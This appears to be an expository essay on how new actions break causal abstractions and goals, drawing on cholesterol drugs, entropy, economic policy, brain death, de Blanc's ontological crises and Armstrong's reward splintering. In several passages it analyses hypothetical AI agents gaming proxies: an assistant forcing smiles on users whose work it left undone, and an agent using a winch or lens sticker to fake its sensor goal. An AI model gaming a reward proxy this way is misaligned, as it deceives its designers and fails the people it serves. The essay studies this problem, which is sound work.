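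As long as people can change only their diet, the total predicts the risk of heart disease correctly in this model. When the total is 1, one kind is high, and each kind is equally likely to be the high one, whatever the diet. The risk is therefore 0.5 at a total of 1 and 0.1 at a total of 0 or 2, and a high-level model with these numbers gives the right probabilities for every diet.

Then doctors gain a treatment that sets both levels directly. They can produce a total of 1 with high LDL, which gives a risk of 0.9, or with high HDL, which gives a risk of 0.1. No equation based on the total can give both risks, and adding diet doesn't supply the missing information. This violates what Xia and Bareinboim call the "abstract invariance condition", which requires that states with the same label lead to the same high-level result.

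The total violated this condition from the start, but this did no harm while diet was the only thing people could change, because diet always produced the two kinds of "1" in equal proportions.

Xia and Bareinboim fix this by using the difference, LDL minus HDL, which also has three values and so is no more detailed than the total. It groups "both high" with "both low", which have the same effect, and separates the two states that have the same total. Even a yes-or-no variable would be enough to predict heart disease, with "yes" for high LDL and low HDL.

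A new action can therefore require a different grouping, which need not be finer. But if a goal is defined in terms of total cholesterol, regrouping removes the variable the goal refers to.

### Refining a variable, step by step

The more cautious remedy is refinement, which separates states without merging any others. Here is how it works for the assistant, starting from H = S.

1. Find a label that covers two detailed states which the agent can now produce and which lead to different results. "Happy" covers smiling users who are content and smiling users who are not, and only the content ones return.
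2. Replace the variable with finer ones that separate these states. H gives way to C and S.
3. Write the equations for the new variables and check every action again. A split may reveal that some other label also covers states with different results, so repeat until none does.
4. Restate the goal in the new variables. The old goal approved of content, smiling users and disapproved of discontented, unsmiling ones. It was silent on the rest.

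A computer with access to the detailed model could carry out the first three steps. The last step requires a judgement about what the goal was for, which the model does not contain.

In this example, a single refinement returns the assistant to the detailed model with its four variables W, C, S and R, although neither reading of the goal requires all four. If the goal is contentment, W, C and R are enough. If it is smiles, the assistant can use W, S and R with the repaired law R = W. It needs both C and S only while the choice between the two readings remains open.

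Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, avoid splitting by keeping the coarse variable and interpreting an intervention on it as a random choice among the detailed interventions it covers. In their example, two insurance companies sell two cheap plans and an expensive one. One cheap plan pays a claim with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, so "buy a cheap plan" has no single effect. But four in five of the first company's cheap plans are the better one, so a customer who buys a cheap plan there in the usual way has a 0.74 chance that a claim is paid. At the second company the proportions are reversed, and the chance is 0.26.

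These figures are useful to someone who takes whichever cheap plan the company offers. But a customer who learns to tell the plans apart can choose the good one and get 0.9 at either company. The average depended on how people used to end up with a plan, and the new ability changes that.

The same is true of the assistant. Suppose it produces a fraction *q* of smiles directly and the rest by doing the task well. Then the chance that a smiling user returns is 1 − *q*/2, which is 1 if the assistant never forces a smile and 0.5 if it always does. The relationship between smiles and return now depends partly on the assistant's own behavior, so the assistant can't treat it as fixed when deciding whether to change that behavior.

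### Two rooms and a safe

In reinforcement learning, a close parallel to refinement is bisimulation, a rule for deciding which states an agent may treat as one. Under the standard definition, given by Rosas (2026) in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, two states may share a group only if, for every action, they give the same immediate reward and the same probability of moving into each group. The idea goes back to work on Markov chains, where modellers use it to decide which states they can lump together without making predictions worse.

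The definition's requirements apply to every action, so a new action adds requirements without removing any, as a larger intervention set does. If the old actions keep their rewards and effects, the coarsest valid grouping can therefore only stay the same or become finer.

In a simple example, two rooms, A and B, each have a door to a separate landing. The agent can walk through the door in either direction, which earns nothing, or rest, which earns 1 in a room and nothing on a landing. Both rooms give the same rewards and lead to a landing, and both landings give the same rewards and lead to a room. The agent can therefore plan with just two groups, "room" and "landing".

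Each room has a safe, and the agent now learns to open safes. The safe in room A contains a prize worth 10, and the safe in room B is empty. Opening either safe ends the task. The new action does nothing on a landing.

The two rooms now give different rewards for the same action, so they belong in separate groups. The landings then have to be separated too, although there is nothing to open on either of them, because walking from one leads to the room with the prize and walking from the other leads to the room without it. The two groups have become four, one for each place, so the abstraction no longer groups any places together.

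If both safes had contained the same prize, we could have kept the same two groups. The split is needed because the rooms differ in a way that the new action makes relevant, not because the action is new.

Relabelling actions sometimes avoids a split. Suppose both safes contain the prize, but one key opens the safe in room A and another opens the safe in room B. Bisimulation separates the rooms because the same key has different effects in them. An MDP homomorphism, a more flexible kind of grouping, can match different actions in different states. It keeps the two rooms together and describes the actions as "use the right key" and "use the wrong key". Rosas gives the example of walking, where "advance the free leg" means moving the right leg or the left, depending on which one is on the ground. The agent still needs to know which room it is in when it picks up a key, but it can leave that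 detail out of its plan.

### Does the abstraction collapse?

If each new action can only split groups, an agent that keeps gaining actions might end up with the detailed model, and in the worst case this happens quickly. Suppose rooms differ in ten independent yes-or-no features, and each new tool makes a different one matter. Each tool then doubles the number of kinds of room, so ten tools turn one kind into 1,024.

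A theoretical result in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) supports the same conclusion. The paper treats two models as equivalent if they give the same results when an agent uses them to evaluate a chosen set of policies (rules for picking actions) with a chosen set of functions that estimate future reward. As these sets grow, fewer models are good enough for planning, until only a perfect description of the environment remains. Restricting the sets avoids this, for example by including only the estimates that the agent's software can represent.

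An abstraction collapses if it has to be exactly right about everything, but most agents need less. In *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Abel (2020) asks that an abstraction preserve nearly optimal behaviour, be easy to construct, and reduce planning or learning time. A model that keeps every distinction preserves good behaviour very well but doesn't reduce that time.

Rosas proposes a rule for deciding how much detail to keep. An agent that learns with a coarse model can misjudge how good a state is, either because it hasn't finished learning within the model or because the model lumps together states that differ in value. Rosas proves that the total error is at most the sum of a learning error and an abstraction error, divided by 1 − γ, where γ is a number below 1 that measures how much the agent values later rewards compared with immediate ones. With γ = 0.9, the limit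 is ten times the sum.

An agent should start with a coarse model and refine it once the learning error has fallen to about the size of the abstraction error. Until then, practice with the coarse model helps more than extra detail would, but afterwards the model's coarseness is the main limit on the agent.

Rosas tested this on three small standard problems. In Four Rooms the agent finds its way through connected rooms, in Taxi it collects and delivers a passenger, and in DoorKey it fetches a key to open a door. The table gives the share of state and action detail that each method retained. For the adaptive method, this share was measured when the agent first behaved optimally.

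| Problem | State-action pairs | Exact bisimulation | MDP homomorphism | Adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 1,664 | 1.0 | 0.952 | 0.318 |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.159 |
| DoorKey | 1,165 | 1.0 | 0.201 | 0.133 |

Exact bisimulation didn't reduce the detail in any of the three, even though no agent had gained an action. An agent could still behave optimally with between an eighth and a third of the detail. The adaptive method can make this reduction because it allows errors in value that don't change which action is best.

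The kind of detail that agents could drop also varied. It was mostly about states in Four Rooms and mostly about actions in Taxi, since picking up and dropping off matter only in a few situations.

Another test is closer to the case of an agent gaining actions. The agent looks after a ring of computers and can reboot one at a time, so each extra computer doubles the number of states and adds an action. As the ring grew, the agent needed a smaller share of the full detail to get within 1% of the best performance. This is encouraging, but each ring was a separate problem with a fixed set of actions. Rosas did not test an agent that gains an action partway through, and all the problems were small enough to list every state.

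The two-room example shows why a new action may damage an abstraction less than bisimulation suggests. Suppose opening a safe carries a penalty of 12. Opening one is then not worthwhile even for the prize of 10, and an agent that never opens a safe can go on planning with "room" and "landing". Exact bisimulation would still separate all four places, because the safes still differ. Similarly, when the smile carried a penalty of 0.25, the assistant could do the right thing without knowing what "happy" meant.

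Refinement can protect a goal from a bad model of the world, but all these methods use a known reward to decide which differences matter. Suppose the assistant's reward is 1 whenever H=1, its designers wrote H = S, and its work ends with the smile. Smiling users then give a reward of 1 whether or not they are content, so neither bisimulation nor the adaptive rule gives any reason to separate the two cases. (If returning users brought further reward, the difference would show up.) The assistant can estimate value perfectly, with no learning or abstraction error, and still force smiles on users whose work it has left undone.

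## Where have new means of intervention broken concepts people relied on?

New means of intervention have broken useful concepts in physics, economics, medicine and law. In the first three cases below, a prediction failed, but people could still say what they wanted. In the fourth, doctors and lawmakers found that nobody had settled what "dead" meant, even though laws and duties depended on the definition.

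| Concept | What people could do before | New means | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of a gas | Change its volume, temperature or pressure | A piston that only some of the gas can pass through (imaginary) | The second law, as applied to the old variables |
| Effect of a tax credit on investment | Change taxes for good | A credit that firms expect to end | The forecast |
| HDL cholesterol as a cause of good health | Exercise, lose weight, stop smoking | A drug that raises HDL directly | The prediction of fewer heart attacks |
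| Death | Little to keep one vital function going without the others | The mechanical ventilator | The meaning of the word in new cases |

### Entropy and the two kinds of argon

Physicists use entropy to work out, among other things, how much useful work they can get from a system. In one example, a diaphragm across the middle of a box separates equal amounts of two different gases at the same temperature and pressure. If someone removes the diaphragm, the gases mix and the entropy rises by nR ln 2, where n is the total number of moles of gas and R is the gas constant. For one mole, the rise is about 5.8 joules per kelvin.

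The formula gives the same entropy increase for any two different gases, however similar they are. If both sides hold the same gas, the entropy doesn't rise. Physicists call this drop to zero the Gibbs paradox, after J. Willard Gibbs, who described it in the 1870s. Textbooks usually resolve it with quantum mechanics, but Jaynes (1992) argues in *The Gibbs Paradox* that Gibbs had already explained it without quantum mechanics.

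On this explanation, the entropy change depends on what it would take to restore the original state. Restoring two different gases means returning each to its own side, which requires some change elsewhere, such as lowering a weight. Restoring a single gas only requires putting the diaphragm back, because the original description didn't specify which molecules were on which side. Entropy is therefore a property of a description in a few chosen variables, and measures how many detailed states fit that description. Two experimenters who use different variables can correctly assign different entropies to the same collection of atoms.

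Jaynes concludes that the second law, which says that total entropy doesn't fall, holds only while all manipulations stay within the chosen variables. Someone who controls another variable can produce what looks like a violation.

Jaynes illustrates this with a story about argon. As far as anyone can measure, all argon is alike, so physicists assign zero entropy change to mixing two samples. But suppose there are two kinds, A1 and A2, identical except that only A2 dissolves in an undiscovered element called Whifnium. If by a rare chance someone filled the left of a box with pure A1 and the right with pure A2, no measurement would reveal it or contradict the figure of zero.

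In the next century, Whifnium becomes available. Experimenters can now prepare each kind of argon at will and build a piston that lets A2 through but stops A1. Suppose the box holds half a mole of each kind at 300 kelvin.

1. The experimenters put the piston beside the diaphragm and remove the diaphragm.
2. A2 spreads through the piston until its pressure is the same on both sides, so it no longer pushes the piston either way.
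3. A1 can't get through. It pushes the piston along until it fills the whole box, while heat flows in from outside to keep the temperature constant. Doubling the volume of half a mole in this way yields about 864 joules of work.
4. The spreading of A2 has yielded nothing. A second imaginary element, Whafnium, lets A1 through and stops A2, and a piston made of it recovers another 864 joules.

The total is about 1,730 joules, which is the temperature times nR log 2. The mixing that supposedly had no entropy can therefore run a machine.

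An observer who doesn't know about Whifnium sees argon that starts and ends at the same temperature, pressure and energy. Heat has flowed in and turned entirely into work with no other visible change, which would violate the second law. An observer who knows about Whifnium sees no violation, because the argon's entropy has risen by exactly as much as that of its surroundings has fallen. But a third observer could fool the second if A2 itself consisted of two kinds that only a third element could separate.

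The abstraction map sends unmixed and mixed argon to the same high-level state. The old manipulations had the same effects on both, but the pistons get work only from the unmixed argon. No equation in temperature, pressure and volume can express this difference, so physicists have to add a variable for how much of each kind of argon is on each side. They can also keep the old description because, as Jaynes points out, it still gives correct predictions to anyone who doesn't use the new elements.

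Jaynes describes the discovery of isotopes, forms of an element that differ in mass, as very nearly a real instance of this story. The discovery left textbook writers unsure whether to count the entropy of mixing isotopes.

Many physicists and philosophers dislike the idea that entropy depends on the experimenter. The philosopher David Albert objects that milk disperses in coffee whatever anybody knows about the molecules, so human ignorance can't be part of the reason. Zhang (2026), in *Classical Resolution of the Gibbs Paradox from the Equal Probability Principle*, defends an informational view like Jaynes's against the charge of subjectivity. Zhang argues that information has an objective consequence because it determines how much work someone can extract in a controlled way. In Zhang's example, even if the gases are identical, someone who knew which side each particle came from could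 in principle build a membrane that let only one group through.

The reply is right about the work, but knowledge alone isn't enough to extract it. An experimenter who had read all about Whifnium but owned none would get no work from the argon. In Jaynes's story, what people know and what they can do both change, and Jaynes ties the greater knowledge to greater control.

Two philosophers of physics, Wayne Myrvold and David Wallace, emphasize the role of control in thermodynamics. Myrvold develops a view that goes back to James Clerk Maxwell, on which heat, work and entropy make sense only relative to the means available for learning about and manipulating a system. A being that could steer single molecules would have no use for our distinction between heat and work. Wallace treats thermodynamics as a control theory, which describes the changes an agent can bring about with a fixed list of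 operations. The usual results follow if the list doesn't include measuring the system and choosing the next operation based on the outcome. If it does, the agent may be able to do things that ordinary thermodynamics rules out, and a full accounting has to include the resources needed to store and erase the measurement outcomes.

This largely answers Albert's objection. The milk disperses for everyone, and how much work a given set of tools can extract from a given system is as much a physical fact as the system's mass, though it depends on the tools as well as the system.

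Nobody wants low entropy for its own sake, so the argon case is a failed prediction. But an engineer may well have the goal of wasting no useful energy. Pulling out the diaphragm in the example wasted no usable energy before Whifnium became available, but wastes 1,730 joules afterwards. If "useful" means useful with the tools at hand, the goal still means the same thing, but what the engineer must do to meet it changes.

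### Economic laws and changes of policy

Economists, who study real manipulations, have worried about the same problem since at least the 1940s. Haavelmo (1944), in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, a chapter of *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, uses a car as an example. Someone driving on a flat, dry road could find a very accurate relation between the position of the throttle and the car's top speed. That relation is good enough for driving, but a change in any working part may destroy it. Haavelmo therefore says that it has little "autonomy", a term borrowed from the economist Ragnar Frisch. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have much more autonomy, because each describes one part of the mechanism whatever happens to the others.

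By this definition, a relation is more autonomous when it holds in a larger class of the structures an economy might conceivably have. A relation derived by combining two others is usually less autonomous than either of them, and never more.

Haavelmo's main example concerns banks. Simplified, it has three relations:

- Banks lend more than they receive in deposits when their interest rate is below a certain "normal" rate, and less when it is above.
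- Prices rise in proportion to this excess lending.
- Banks raise their rate for as long as lending exceeds deposits, and lower it when lending falls short.

Suppose that a given amount of excess lending makes prices rise by 2% a year and leads banks to raise their rate by one percentage point a year. Prices then rise 2% for every point the rate rises. Cutting the rate below the normal one would also raise prices, because it brings excess lending. An official who wanted lower prices and relied on the observed pattern might wrongly conclude that banks should cut their rate.

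The third relation was only the banks' habit, so it is a mistake to treat it as permanent. When a new policy replaces that habit, the link between prices and interest rates disappears, but the first two relations still hold. An intervention on a structural causal model likewise replaces some relations and leaves the rest unchanged. Haavelmo warns that no formal method shows which relations will still hold after a change. The data fit both a permanent relation and a habit, so an economist has to know something about banks to tell which it is.

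In 1962 Leonid Hurwicz made this idea the definition of a structural model. Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, reports that Hurwicz's definition calls a relationship structural if it is invariant under a class of policy interventions, and that it then gives valid forecasts for policies in that class. Heckman (2022), in *Econometric Causality*, explicitly states that the class need not contain every intervention. Sims (2002), in *Structural VAR's*, adds that the model must specify how each intervention corresponds to a change in its own parts, as the intervention map ω does. Hurwicz tied the validity of a model to a stated class of interventions 55 years before Rubenstein and colleagues did so for causal abstraction.

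Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, gave a reason to expect forecasts from economic models to fail whenever a government changes its policy. The models' equations summarise the decisions of people and firms, which depend on what they expect to happen. A new policy changes those expectations, and therefore the equations that economists were using to forecast its effects.

One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for buying machines. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such credits with a method that treats every tax change as permanent. But governments use the credit to fight recessions by getting firms to buy machines sooner, before the credit ends.

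Suppose a machine costs 100 and the credit is 10%. As in Lucas's calculation, the yearly cost of capital is 14% and machines lose 15% of their value each year through wear. Leaving out the tax on profits doesn't affect the comparison. The cost of using the machine for a year is its price plus a year's interest, minus its value at the end of the year. A credit next year lowers that final value, because buyers can then get new machines at a discount.

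| Situation | Price plus interest | Expected value after a year | Cost of a year's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit, none expected | 114 | 85 | 29 |
| Permanent credit | 102.6 | 76.5 | 26.1 |
| Credit now, certain to end next year | 102.6 | 85 | 17.6 |
| No credit now, one chance in five of one next year | 114 | 83.3 | 30.7 |

In Lucas's model, the capital that firms want changes in proportion to this cost. The standard method compares the first two rows and finds a saving of 2.9. But if the credit is absent for five years on average and then available for one, and firms know this, switching it on moves them from the last row to the third, a saving of 13.1. The effect on the capital that firms want is then about 4.5 times the standard forecast. If the credit came and went every other year, the effect would be about seven times the forecast. Lucas expects the true ratio to be somewhat smaller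 than 4.5, because firms take time to adjust, but still thinks the credit may be several times as powerful as the standard estimates imply.

The description "a 10% credit" covers both permanent and temporary credits, which have very different effects. A forecaster can ignore the difference as long as firms expect every credit to last, but not once the government starts offering temporary ones.

Lucas applies the same reasoning to the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In his model, sellers see the price of their own product immediately but learn the general price level only later. When all prices rise unexpectedly, each seller mistakes part of the rise for extra demand for their product and produces more. As long as average inflation stays about the same, the data show a steady trade-off between inflation and output. But if a government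 tries to exploit this trade-off by permanently raising inflation, sellers come to expect the higher inflation, and there is no lasting gain in output.

The trade-off also weakens if policy makes the general price level less predictable. Suppose that the seller's own market and the general price level at first contribute equally to the variance of surprises in the seller's price. The seller then attributes half of any surprise to their own market. If the variance of the general price level triples, that share falls to a quarter, and output responds half as much.

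In these examples, only the predictions failed. "Investment", "inflation" and "output" mean the same after the new policy as before it, so a government that wants more investment still has a clear goal, even though its forecast is wrong.

Lucas's remedy was to forecast the effects of policy rules instead of single decisions. If the public knows the rule, economists can hope to work out how people will respond to it, so policy makers who want reliable forecasts have to tell citizens what the rule is. Lucas saw no way to forecast the effects of arbitrary, unannounced decisions.

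Other economists looked for deeper quantities, such as people's preferences and the technology of production, that would stay fixed whatever the government did. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, calls the results "at best, mixed" and notes that economic data have yielded few stable quantities of this kind. Some researchers turned to describing the data more closely with fewer assumptions, and others to natural experiments, where events outside the researcher's control imitate a randomised trial. Rust, in *The Limits of Inference with Theory*, raises the possibility that policy affects every quantity.

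A less ambitious response goes back to Jacob Marschak in 1953. To answer a particular policy question, an economist needs only some combination of the model's quantities that stays the same under the policies being considered. This is often much easier to estimate than the individual quantities that would stay the same under every policy. Heckman calls the principle "Marschak's Maxim". The model may be useless for the next kind of policy, but that limitation is acceptable if the economist can build another one.

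### A drug that raised the "good" cholesterol

One example from medicine, in which people died, involves HDL cholesterol. Doctors used to call it "good" because people with more of it have fewer heart attacks. In large studies from the 1980s, each additional milligram per decilitre was associated with a 2% to 3% lower risk of coronary disease. The usual ways to raise HDL were exercise, losing weight and giving up smoking, which all tend to protect the heart. Anyone who raised their HDL in these ways could expect to benefit, whether or not the HDL itself had any effect.

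Torcetrapib, a Pfizer drug, raised HDL directly by blocking a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles and into others, including LDL, the "bad" kind. In the ILLUMINATE trial, 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease took a statin, a standard drug for lowering LDL, and half of them also took torcetrapib. After a year, the torcetrapib group's HDL was 72% higher and its LDL 25% lower than at the start of the trial, and both changes should have lowered the patients' risk.

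Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006, and the researchers published the results the following year. In the torcetrapib group, 93 patients (1.2%) had died, compared with 59 (0.8%) in the group taking only the statin. The risk of death was 58% higher with the drug, and the risk of a major cardiovascular event was 25% higher.

One explanation is that HDL was never protective. Like the smile in the example of the assistant, it would then have gone with good outcomes only because they shared a cause. Another is that HDL does protect, but the drug did harm in other ways. Torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure by about 5 millimetres of mercury and increased levels of aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. On this view, giving torcetrapib was what philosophers of science call a "fat-handed" intervention on HDL, meaning one that changes several things at once.

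Researchers measured the changes in blood pressure and aldosterone separately from the deaths, which gave good evidence that the drug did more than raise HDL. Without those measurements, the second explanation could have been an excuse, like insisting that a forced smile doesn't count because the user failed to come back. We can't tell from ILLUMINATE alone how much of the harm the blood pressure and aldosterone changes caused, or whether raising HDL would have helped without them.

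Later evidence makes it unlikely that raising HDL in this way does much good. Evacetrapib, a related drug without torcetrapib's effect on aldosterone, more than doubled HDL in a trial of about 12,000 patients but did not reduce cardiovascular events. A third drug, anacetrapib, reduced major coronary events from 11.8% to 10.8% of patients in a trial of about 30,000, but it also lowered LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, by enough to account for the benefit. In a genetic study published in 2012, people with an inherited variant that raises HDL without much affecting other blood fats had about as many heart attacks as everybody else. If HDL protects the heart, they should have had about 13% fewer.

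Some researchers responded by refining the variable. They proposed that heart disease risk depends on how well HDL particles remove cholesterol from cells, not on how much HDL the blood contains. This measure predicts heart disease better than the amount of HDL does, but a better predictor can still be a poor target for intervention. In a trial of about 18,000 patients published in 2024, an infusion designed to increase cholesterol removal also did not significantly reduce cardiovascular events in the main analysis.

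The amount of HDL in the blood remained well defined throughout, and judged by that alone, the drug would have been a great success. But doctors also knew that they wanted their patients to live, so they counted the deaths against the drug at once.

### What the ventilator did to death

For most of history, heartbeat, breathing and brain function failed together. A person who stopped breathing lost their heartbeat within minutes, and a person whose heart stopped soon lost all brain function. Doctors could determine death by whichever sign was easiest to check, and families, priests and courts could rely on the result.

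After the mechanical ventilator came into wide use in the 1950s, the signs of death no longer always occurred together. The heart has its own pacemaker and can keep beating without the brain as long as it gets oxygen. In 1959 the French neurologists Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon described patients on ventilators whose hearts were beating but who showed no sign of any brain function. They called the condition *coma dépassé*, a state beyond coma.

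In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School, led by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher, proposed to count such patients as dead. The patient had to be unresponsive, without reflexes, and unable to breathe during three minutes off the ventilator. A flat trace of the brain's electrical activity would help to confirm the diagnosis. Doctors had to rule out extreme cold and sedative drugs, and repeat the tests after at least 24 hours. The committee gave two reasons for a new criterion. Patients like these were a burden on their families and on hospitals, and the old criteria could cause controversy over obtaining organs for transplants. (Surgeons had performed the first human heart transplant the year before.)

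The Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law that a US presidential commission endorsed in 1981, defines death as either irreversible loss of circulation and breathing or "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". Most US states adopted it or a similar law.

### Did the value change, or only its criterion?

Also in 1981, James Bernat, Charles Culver and Bernard Gert argued that only the criterion for death had changed. They separated the criterion from the definition of death and from the tests that doctors use. They defined death as the permanent loss of functioning of the organism as a whole. Their criterion was loss of function in the whole brain, because the brain integrates the body's organs, and bedside tests show whether a patient meets that criterion. The heartbeat had been a good criterion only because it used to stop when the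 organism stopped functioning as a whole.

This account depends on a claim about physiology, which the neurologist Alan Shewmon challenged in 1998. Shewmon collected about 175 cases in which the body had survived for at least a week after a diagnosis of brain death, sometimes for months or years. Such bodies can heal wounds, fight infections and, in children, grow, so they seem to have a good deal of integration without a working brain. In 2008 the US President's Council on Bioethics conceded much of the point. A majority of its members kept the brain criterion but justified it on the new ground that an organism must be able to interact with its environment to get what it needs, chiefly by breathing and being conscious.

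Some other philosophers define death as the permanent loss of the capacity for consciousness, even if the brain stem still keeps the body breathing. Others consider a body with a beating heart to be alive.

The earlier example of "happy", where two signs left four possible definitions, helps explain why the cases before the ventilator couldn't decide between these views. Here there are three signs, which can combine in eight ways. People used to meet only two of these combinations for any length of time, one with all the functions present and one with all of them absent. Each of the other six could be counted as dead or not, which gives 64 ways to extend the word "dead" to them. Many of these would be silly, and some of the combinations may be impossible to sustain, but past usage doesn't rule out any of the 64.

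Doctors in California declared 13-year-old Jahi McMath brain-dead in December 2013 after complications from surgery. Her family moved her to New Jersey, whose law lets people reject the brain criterion on religious grounds. California issued a death certificate that put her death in 2013, and New Jersey issued another when her heart stopped in 2018, so for four and a half years she was legally dead in one state and alive in the other.

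Philosophers of technology call this kind of event "conceptual disruption". A new technology produces cases to which an existing concept doesn't clearly apply, or to which several concepts apply with conflicting results. Philip Nickel argues that the resulting moral uncertainty is itself a harm, because people who have to act no longer know what their duties are. Guido Löhr asks whether such technologies change concepts or only the conditions under which people apply them. He doubts that philosophers need to decide this for each concept. He attributes the disruption to changes in the inferences people may draw between concepts.

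Calling a patient dead used to mean that doctors could stop treatment, surgeons could take organs, the family could hold a funeral and heirs could inherit. A warm body with a beating heart meant that they could not. The ventilator produced patients for whom both sets of conclusions seemed to follow.

Courts and hospitals have since come to accept that doctors may withdraw a ventilator from a living patient who would not have wanted it, so stopping treatment no longer requires a declaration of death. This removes much of the Harvard committee's first reason for a new criterion. The second reason remains because surgeons follow the "dead donor rule", which forbids causing a donor's death by taking organs. The physician Robert Truog has argued for giving up the rule and relying on the consent of patients who are close to death, so that transplantation wouldn't depend on the definition of death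 either.

The dispute was still open at the start of 2026. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for US states, had tried to revise the 1981 Act but paused in 2023 without reaching agreement. That same year, medical societies led by the American Academy of Neurology issued a guideline that lets doctors declare brain death even if the hypothalamus, a part of the brain, still regulates hormones. This is hard to reconcile with a law that requires the loss of "all functions of the entire brain". In July 2025, three physicians argued in the *New York Times* that the definition should also cover irreversibly comatose patients on life support, which would increase the supply of organs.

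Another new technique, normothermic regional perfusion, has unsettled the older half of the law. Doctors declare death after a donor's heart has been stopped for several minutes. Surgeons then block the arteries to the brain and use a pump to restart circulation in the rest of the body, which keeps the organs in good condition. Supporters say that the donor is dead because nobody will restore blood flow to the brain. The American College of Physicians called for a pause in 2021, partly because restarting circulation seems to undo the condition for declaring death. "Irreversible" could mean that circulation cannot return or that nobody will let it return, and the difference hardly mattered until surgeons had a reason to restart it.

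The main value that people rely on in the dispute over brain death has changed little. They agree that doctors owe living patients a protection they don't owe corpses, and hardly anyone wants surgeons to take hearts from people who could recover. The legal criterion for death did change. But saying that only the criterion changed assumes that the definition was already settled, and people who accept the same facts about a patient still disagree about whether the patient is alive. Doctors could use better data on HDL to learn which drugs save lives. They can use more measurements of a brain-dead patient to correct a wrong diagnosis or refute a claim about what the brain does for the body, but not to determine which of the lost functions made the patient someone to protect.

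## How does gaining an action differ from learning a fact or exploiting a proxy?

The ventilator made "dead" unclear because of what it let doctors do, and it added little to what they knew.

The commuting condition, τ(P[i]) = Q[ω(i)] for every i in I, helps to distinguish gaining an action from learning a fact or exploiting a proxy. An agent that gains an action enlarges I, while an agent that learns a fact replaces its detailed model and therefore P. An agent that exploits a proxy, a goal that only roughly matches what people want, may change neither I nor P. Its predictions can all be right even though its goal ranks the outcomes badly.

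### A corridor with one square too many

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent whose goal is a utility function U, which assigns a number to each state in the agent's model of the world. If the agent adopts a better model with different states, U assigns no numbers to them, so the agent can't plan until it has translated its goal into the new states. For example, an agent that uses classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. The quantum model that replaces its old one may contain no atoms.

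De Blanc proposes finding a map φ from new states to old ones and valuing each new state by the old state it corresponds to. The new utility function is then U∘φ. The map can be uncertain. For example, a new state might correspond to either of two old states, each with probability 0.5.

The procedure for finding φ works on models with a finite number of states. Each model has a table for every action that gives the probability of moving from one state to another. Another table gives what the agent observes in each state.

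1. Pick a candidate φ, and a second map that goes back from old states to new ones.
2. For each action, translate a new state into the old model, predict the result there, and translate the prediction back. Measure how far it is from what the new model predicts directly, then do the same in the other direction.
3. Compare the two models' predicted observations in the same way.
4. Add up the differences and adjust both maps to make the total as small as possible.

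(The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to say how badly one probability distribution approximates another.)

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best result from ten runs of a simple search matched the new ends with the old ends, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle square almost evenly between the old second and third. The translated goal gives 1 to the right end and 0 to every other square, which is what most people would expect.

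De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's actions never change, and the paper leaves open what to do when someone replaces the agent's motors.

Suppose instead that the agent has known from the start that the corridor has five squares and that the right-hand wall would slide if pulled hard enough, but it has no way to move the wall. Then somebody fits the agent with a winch. Standing in the second square, the agent pulls the wall up beside itself and is now at the right end of a corridor two squares long.

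The agent has learned nothing about corridors, since its model always correctly predicted what would happen if the wall moved. But "the right end" used to be both the fifth square and the square beside the right wall. Now that the agent can move the wall with the winch, those can be different squares.

De Blanc's procedure can't handle the winch, because step 2 compares the two models' predictions for every action and the old four-square model makes no prediction for the winch. If we left the winch out of the sum, each new state would be matched to the old state that looks and behaves most like it when the agent moves left or right. The sensor reads "right end" beside a wall that the agent has dragged there, which favours treating that square as the goal. But this doesn't help someone who stationed the agent in the fifth square to open a door there.

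One way to avoid an ontological crisis is to state the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same whatever model it adopts. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and an agent may find ways to manipulate a signal that only stands in for it. A goal such as "read 'right end' on the sensor" would remain well defined however much the agent learned, but the agent could use a winch or a sticker over the lens to get that reading without doing what the designers wanted.

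The two kinds of trouble also differ in how much warning they give. An agent with a correct detailed model can work out what a winch would do to "the right end" before anyone installs one. An agent with a wrong model can't check its goal against a better model that it doesn't have yet. (Some cases are mixed. The decision makers that Halpern and colleagues describe learn a fact, but the fact is that they have an action they didn't know about.)

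### When the features of a label come apart

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, covers all of these cases with one idea in *Reward splintering for AI design*. He starts by observing that most labels stand for a bundle of features that usually occur together. "Happiness", for example, goes with a sense of well-being, smiles, certain chemicals in the brain, and saying "I am happy" in surveys.

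**Model splintering** occurs when features that usually occur together under one label stop doing so, so the label applies less well. **Reward splintering** occurs when an agent's reward depends on such a label. More precisely, several reward functions fit all the agent's labelled examples but give very different rewards in the wider world.

Armstrong's main example is an AI that deals with people one at a time. After each interaction, the person clicks a button to say that they are happy or disappointed, and the reward depends on the click. Later the AI starts tracking smiles too, and finds that in its old records they match the clicks almost perfectly. Armstrong would say that the rewarded feature has now splintered, since the reward might have been for clicks or for smiles. The reward itself has not yet splintered, because on the data so far, whatever maximises one maximises the other.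 It does splinter once the AI meets people who smile and leave without clicking, or bored people who click at random.

Learning more doesn't always make this worse. Suppose the AI is both a police officer and a social worker. In training, it was rewarded for enforcing the law and for making people happy, but never in the same situation. When the two first conflict, its training examples don't show how to weigh them. It might then notice that its programmers approved of both, and infer a more general reward, based on their approval, that also covers the conflict.

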